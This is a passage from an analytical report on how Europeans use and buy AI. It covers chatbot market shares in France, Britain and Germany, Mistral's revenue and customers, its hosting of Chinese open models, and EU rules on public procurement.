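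None of the surveys above is a conjoint experiment. Bitkom's cloud questions come closest, but they cover each drawback separately and do not vary its size. An experiment on AI could also list "German", "French" and "American" as separate origins, which would show whether a German company would give up anything for Mistral in particular. The choices would still be hypothetical, since respondents would not have to pay for the product they picked. In company surveys, researchers would also need to question the people who approve AI purchases.

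## Records of what Europeans use and buy

Most Europeans who use a chatbot use an American one. Even in France, only about one chatbot user in sixteen used Mistral's assistant in September 2025. Mistral does better with large companies and governments. By early 2026 its sales had grown twentyfold in a year to an annual rate of more than $400 million, about 60% of it from Europe. Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales were at least 35 times as high. These records contain little information about models that organisations run on their own machines, which is how most of Mistral's customers use its models.

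### Chatbot use in France, Britain and Germany

In September 2025, 24.5 million people in France used a chatbot, three times as many as a year earlier. ChatGPT had 21.6 million visitors that month, Gemini had 2.8 million and Mistral's chatbot came third with 1.5 million, according to *Young People at the Forefront of the Conversational AI Revolution* by Médiamétrie, the company that measures French television and internet audiences.

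UKOM, which oversees online audience measurement in Britain, published similar figures for December 2025. The table shows both sets as shares of all chatbot users, along with results from the German survey in Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz 2026* (2026). Many people use several chatbots, so the columns can total more than 100%.

| Product | France, September 2025 | Britain, December 2025 | Germany, early 2026 (survey) |
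|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 88% | 81% | 71% |
| Gemini | 11% | 20% | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4% | 10% | 43% |
| Perplexity | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek | No figure | 4% | 8% |
| Claude | No figure | 2% | 5% |
| Mistral | 6% | Not among the nine products listed | 4% |

The smallest product on the British list, the writing tool QuillBot, had 387,000 users, or just under 2% of the total. Mistral is not on the list, so it had fewer users than QuillBot if the list is complete down to that size.

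Gemini and Copilot look much stronger in Germany than in Britain, partly because the two counts use different methods. The British count leaves out AI inside other products, such as Google Search and WhatsApp, and in June 2025 it also left out the Gemini and Copilot iPhone apps, UKOM noted. The German figures come from a survey, whose respondents can count all of these. They are also newer, and Gemini's British audience nearly doubled in the last three months of 2025.

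A second German survey found even less use of Mistral. ZNetwork's *What Germans Think About AI* puts use of ChatGPT at 85%, DeepSeek at 4%, Claude at 3% and Mistral's Le Chat at 1%. It also found that 20% used DeepL, a translation service from Cologne. A European AI product can therefore become widely used in Germany, though DeepL does a narrower job than a chatbot.

French people who try Mistral mostly seem to keep using another AI product as well. Arcep's *Baromètre du numérique* (2026), an official French survey of 4,145 people from June 2025, found that about half of AI users used more than one product. ChatGPT was the main one for 63% of them, Gemini for 13%, and all the others, including Mistral's, for 24%. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, by the OECD's AI policy team, found the same habit in web traffic from 37 countries, many of them European. It counts only visitors to ChatGPT,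 Claude and Gemini, because people who use other chatbots almost always visit one of those three too.

All these national figures predate the American order of June 2026, and Claude's are badly out of date. Claude had 3.3% of worldwide visits to chatbot websites in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market*, and 11.7% by October, according to the marketing firm Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). The two rankings may not cover the same sites, but Claude did grow, with monthly visits rising from 290 million to 1.25 billion.

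Mistral is not among the seven chatbots in the October ranking. It presumably had fewer visits than Copilot, the least visited of them, which had about 75 million. Mistral could still have grown a good deal in Europe since the order, because reaching 75 million would take 1.5 million people each visiting 50 times a month.

### What the counts miss

Copilot gets 0.7% of worldwide visits to chatbot websites, yet 43% of German AI users say they use it. Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and its office software, so many people use it without ever opening its website. Web visits also leave out phone apps and companies' API use.

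Another common measure, from the analytics company Statcounter, is each chatbot's share of the clicks that chatbots send to other websites. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) puts ChatGPT at 76.85% worldwide in April 2026. This share depends on how often a chatbot shows links and how often people follow them, though news reports often describe it as market share. DeepSeek had 0.02% of these clicks in March (Statcounter, 2026), compared with 3.2% of visits in February.

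Statcounter does report Europe separately. ITdaily's *ChatGPT Crushes Other Chatbots (in Market Share)* put Copilot's 2025 share at 11% in Europe and 4.5% worldwide. Europeans who want to avoid American AI may already have it through office software their employer pays for.

Self-hosted use is the hardest to see. If a bank downloaded Mistral Large 4 and 5,000 employees used it every day through an internal chat page, the usual records would show very little of this use.

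| Record | What the bank would add to it |
|---|---|
| Visits to chatbot websites | Nothing |
| App downloads | Nothing |
| API traffic | Nothing |
| Downloads of the weights | One, or a few if engineers repeat the download |
| Survey of the employees | Users of "the bank's assistant", probably without Mistral's name |
| Mistral's revenue | The support or licence contract, if the bank has one |

Public figures undercount European use of Chinese models more than use of Mistral's. A company that pays Mistral for help with self-hosting adds to Mistral's revenue, while one that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them without help pays DeepSeek nothing and doesn't report its use. European use of Chinese models is therefore probably higher than any public figure.

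Surveys of companies have the same weakness. In the summer of 2026, no AI-using company in Bitkom's German sample reported using Mistral, although Mistral names BMW as a customer. A sample of 603 companies can easily miss a supplier that concentrates on a few dozen large companies. The person answering the phone survey may also know the name of an internal assistant but not which model runs it.

Download counts are an imperfect substitute for usage records. Mistral's models had passed 100 million downloads by mid-2024, when its chatbot had about a million users, according to the investment research firm Sacra (Asplund, in *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*). Downloads can overstate use, because an automated system may download the same file every time it starts a new server. They can also understate it, because a company may download a file once and copy it internally to serve many people.

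With that caution, the trend has favoured China. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models had about 17% of downloads of new open models over the previous year and American ones just under 16%. API traffic also favours China. OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many companies' models, published a study of its traffic in December 2025 with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Over about a year, its customers sent roughly 14 trillion tokens through DeepSeek's open models and 3 trillion through Mistral's. Europe accounted for about a fifth of spending on OpenRouter, whose customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models. Large companies with their own contracts rarely need such a service, so the study covers little of the market where Mistral is strongest.

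### Mistral's sales

On 11 February 2026 Arthur Mensch told the Financial Times that Mistral's annualised revenue was above $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* explains that this figure is the previous month's sales multiplied by twelve, so Mistral was selling about $33 million a month.

Asplund's estimates for its competitors come from about the same time.

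| Company | Annualised revenue | Date | Compared with Mistral | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | $0.4 billion | January 2026 | 1 | 34 |
| Cohere | $0.24 billion | 2025 | 0.6 | 29 |
| Anthropic | $14 billion | February 2026 | 35 | 27 |
| OpenAI | $20 billion | 2025 | 50 | 25 |

Investors were paying more per dollar of sales for Mistral than for its American rivals, so they expected it to grow faster. In April, Mistral itself forecast that its monthly revenue would reach $80 million by the end of the year, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*. That is an annual rate of $960 million, close to the $1 billion target that Mensch gave in February. Headlines about "a billion in revenue" tend to blur this rate with sales for the whole of 2026, which would be about $680 million if monthly revenue rose by the same amount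 each month.

Anthropic has grown faster still. *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in August at an estimated $47 billion. That is more than three times the February figure, whereas Mistral's target would multiply its sales by 2.4 over most of a year. Even if Mistral hits the target and Anthropic stops growing, Anthropic will still sell about 49 times as much. Mistral gave no new revenue figure when it announced its September funding round, so it is unknown whether the company is on course to meet its target.

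About 60% of Mistral's revenue came from Europe in February, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. Nolan reported a consistent figure in August, with around 40% coming from the US and other non-European customers. Mistral's European sales were therefore about $240 million a year in early 2026. For OpenAI or Anthropic to have sold less than that in Europe, the region would have had to account for under 1.2% of OpenAI's revenue or under 1.7% of Anthropic's. Such low shares are implausible, so both companies almost certainly outsell Mistral in Europe.

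Unlike ChatGPT, which has a huge number of subscribers, Mistral earns its money by selling hosted models, tools for building agents and custom models, and the work of its own engineers inside customers' companies. It had more than 100 large customers in early 2026 and more than 125 by September. Even if all its revenue had come from them, they would have paid less than $4 million a year each on average. A third of its 168 open jobs in the summer were in selling to companies and supporting them, according to a hiring tracker that Nolan cites.

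Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, told Nolan that most customers were on very large deals lasting several years. Such deals make income predictable, but a customer who is disappointed in the second year of a five-year contract keeps paying. Mistral's growth so far therefore shows that it can win large buyers, but whether they are satisfied will become clear when their contracts come up for renewal.

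### Why buyers chose Mistral

Customers' public statements come mostly from announcements that Mistral wrote or approved, and several of the customers own shares in the company. The table covers eight of the customers, and its last column is based mainly on the list of investors in Mistral's September announcement.

| Customer | Results made public | Investor in Mistral? |
|---|---|---|
| French armed forces ministry | None | The French state, through the public bank Bpifrance |
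| Luxembourg government | None | Yes, since September 2026 |
| ASML (chip machines) | Finds errors in sub-systems 70% faster | Yes |
| BNP Paribas (bank) | Checks on clients take days, not weeks | Yes |
| HSBC (bank) | None, only planned uses | Not in the September round |
| CMA CGM (shipping) | Thousands of employees use it; no measured effect | Yes, in 2023 |
| European Patent Office | Transcripts take minutes, not days | No |
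| TotalEnergies (energy) | None, only an aim | Not in the September round |

**Public administration.** Luxembourg, France, Germany, Greece and Estonia were already partners of Mistral in February, and Luxembourg also became a shareholder in September. The European Patent Office has achieved fast transcription, but many other speech models can do this too, including American and Chinese ones.

TIME's profile *Mistral* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement in January 2026 to run Mistral's models on national infrastructure. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders and does not show how much the ministry will use the models. The armed forces already use a Mistral chatbot that has no internet access, but the ministry has not published an evaluation. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warns against dependence on foreign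 models. In May he told French members of parliament that letting such models become entangled with the armed forces would be "irreparable".

The bank BNP Paribas gives the clearest reason of any customer for choosing Mistral, which is control over its data. Its head of digital for global markets credits Mistral with productivity gains in coding, research and surveillance while "maintaining the data control and compliance our business requires". Any supplier could be praised for productivity gains, and the bank gives no figures for them. HSBC agreed in December 2025 to run Mistral's commercial models on its own systems, but it described only planned uses, such as document analysis and translation.

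**Industry.** ASML's 70% is the most precise figure, but nobody has said how long the work took before or how ASML measured the change. In August, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, praised Mistral's plan to build computing capacity in Europe, not its models. The shipping group CMA CGM, which announced a five-year, €100 million agreement in April 2025, told Mistral it valued the technology and Mistral's willingness to develop tools jointly. TotalEnergies says it aims to develop tools to help its geologists.

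None of these customers has published a comparison between Mistral and a rival on the same work. Their results suggest that AI helped them, but a bank might have sped up its checks just as much with Claude. Their reasons for choosing Mistral are more informative than their results, because the customers cite control, joint development and European capacity far more often than model quality.

Companies may also choose Mistral to control costs. Nolan reports that one company ran up a $500 million bill for Claude, and that executives are now nervous about giving staff unlimited access to the strongest models. Mistral offers to do routine work on small specialised models and use a large one only for hard tasks, which makes spending easier to cap. Companies can do the same with other suppliers' models, but they have to build the system themselves.

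### Buyers who chose American or Chinese models

In December 2025 OpenAI announced that BBVA, a Spanish bank, would extend ChatGPT from 11,000 employees to all 120,000. OpenAI reported that employees saved nearly three hours a week on routine tasks and that more than 80% used it daily. These figures also come from the seller, and the time saved is probably the employees' own estimate. But BBVA decided to expand after trying ChatGPT for more than a year, which is better evidence of its usefulness than a first contract.

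The British government has published an evaluation of a large AI trial, which no Mistral customer in the table has done. About 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot for three months in late 2024 and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade separately evaluated its own 1,000 licences and found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. BNP Paribas and ASML might also have reported weaker results if they had looked as closely.

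Estonia is on Mistral's list of government partners, but in February 2025 it announced that it had chosen OpenAI to supply a version of ChatGPT for its secondary schools, with lessons planned to start that autumn. BMW, a Mistral customer, agreed in March 2025 to use Alibaba's Qwen in the voice assistant of cars it builds for China. A local model is the natural choice for the Chinese market, so BMW's decision doesn't show which model is better for Europeans.

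After the June order, the French telecoms company Orange defended running Chinese models on European servers, which gave it control over its data and a stronger model than Mistral then offered. Large buyers rarely choose one country's AI for everything. They buy an American product for general office work and look for something they can control when the data is sensitive or they might be cut off.

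Mistral's work for armies could put off some customers, though Nolan names none that has objected or left. He cites critics, including the pope, who warn that using AI in battlefield decisions carries unacceptable risks and blurs responsibility. Mensch answered that "warfare is all about processing information and taking the right decisions". Switching to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would not resolve a buyer's objection, because all three took contracts from the US Defense Department in 2025. Running Apertus, or a Mistral model with an Apache licence, on the buyer's own machines would at least avoid paying a defence supplier.

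### Chinese models on Mistral's servers

On 11 August 2026 Mistral announced that it would also offer open models from other developers, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. By early December its catalogue included GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and Mistral had moved GLM-5.2 to its list of deprecated and retired models.

Mistral says that different jobs need different models, and that customers want to choose without moving their data to another supplier. The Chinese models run on the same machines as Mistral's own, with the same choice of region and service guarantees. Matan Grinberg, head of the American coding-agent maker Factory, gave this as the reason for using the service. Factory wanted open models under strict regional controls and did not need them to be French.

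The timing suggests that Mistral also hosts Chinese models to keep customers. In August its best general model, Medium 3.5, was far weaker than the Chinese models, so customers who needed more would have gone elsewhere. But Mistral kept the Chinese models after Large 4 gave it a strong model of its own, and the DeepSeek version in its catalogue dates from 17 October, eleven days after the preview of Large 4. For work where GLM-5.3 Flash is better and cheaper, Mistral apparently would rather earn money from hosting it than lose the customer.

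Hosting Chinese models also makes sense given Mistral's investment in data centres. Chips cost the same whether they are busy or idle. Mistral uses them for customers' requests during the day and for training at night, and requests to a Chinese model keep them just as busy during the day as requests to Large 4.

A European service and a European model are therefore separate purchases. A Dutch insurer that picks GLM-5.3 from Mistral's catalogue gets a French contract, the option of processing in Europe and a supplier that European courts can reach. It also gets whatever Z.ai's training put into the weights, and depends on Z.ai for the next version. If the insurer is worried about American court orders or Chinese access to its data, the choice of service matters, and the insurer can use the best model in the catalogue. If it is worried about political slant or hidden behaviour in GLM-5.3, it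 needs a different model.

The warning from Mistral's Pierre Stock about models that leak secrets applies to these weights too. Mistral evidently considers the risk manageable on its own servers, since it offers the models to its customers. Given his warning, customers should ask what checks Mistral runs on these weights before hosting them.

### Rules on buying European

Most public bodies in the EU are not allowed to choose a supplier simply because it is European. The procurement directive of 2014 requires them to treat bidders equally and to judge bids by price and quality. American companies share this protection for many larger contracts, because the EU and the US both belong to the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which China has not joined. In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the Turkish company Kolin that bidders from countries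 without such an agreement cannot claim equal treatment. A city can therefore exclude a Chinese AI company's bid much more easily than an American one's.

These rules are based on the bidder's nationality, not the model's. A German reseller offering Microsoft Copilot counts as a European bidder, as does Mistral when it offers GLM-5.3.

Public bodies have two ways around the limit. Governments can exempt contracts that involve their essential security interests, which covers much defence work. Other bodies can set contract requirements, for example that no foreign authority can access the data, as long as the requirements are relevant to what they are buying. The European Commission did something similar when it rated suppliers on sovereignty for its April 2026 cloud contracts.

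France goes further for its most sensitive data. A law of May 2024 requires state bodies that put such data in a private cloud to use a service that protects it from authorities outside the EU. SecNumCloud, the French security certificate for such services, limits ownership of the provider by non-EU companies to 24% each and 39% combined. These limits can rule out European providers too. Mistral's backers include several American funds, Nvidia and Samsung, but its list of investors does not give the size of each stake, so a ministry that wants Mistral to host sensitive data should ask for those figures.

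Stronger preferences for European suppliers are so far only plans. The Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 encourages public bodies to buy European AI, especially open-source AI, but does not require it. The Commission also planned to propose two laws in 2026, a procurement law favouring European suppliers in strategic sectors and a law on cloud and AI capacity. Parliament and the member states have to agree on both, which usually takes more than a year, so neither is likely to bind public buyers before 2027.

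Governments have found it easier to support Mistral as investors. The EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the September round, and Luxembourg and Bpifrance also took part. This gives Mistral money without a tender, but it complicates later purchases, because Luxembourg's officials, for example, will have to compare rivals with a company their own government partly owns.
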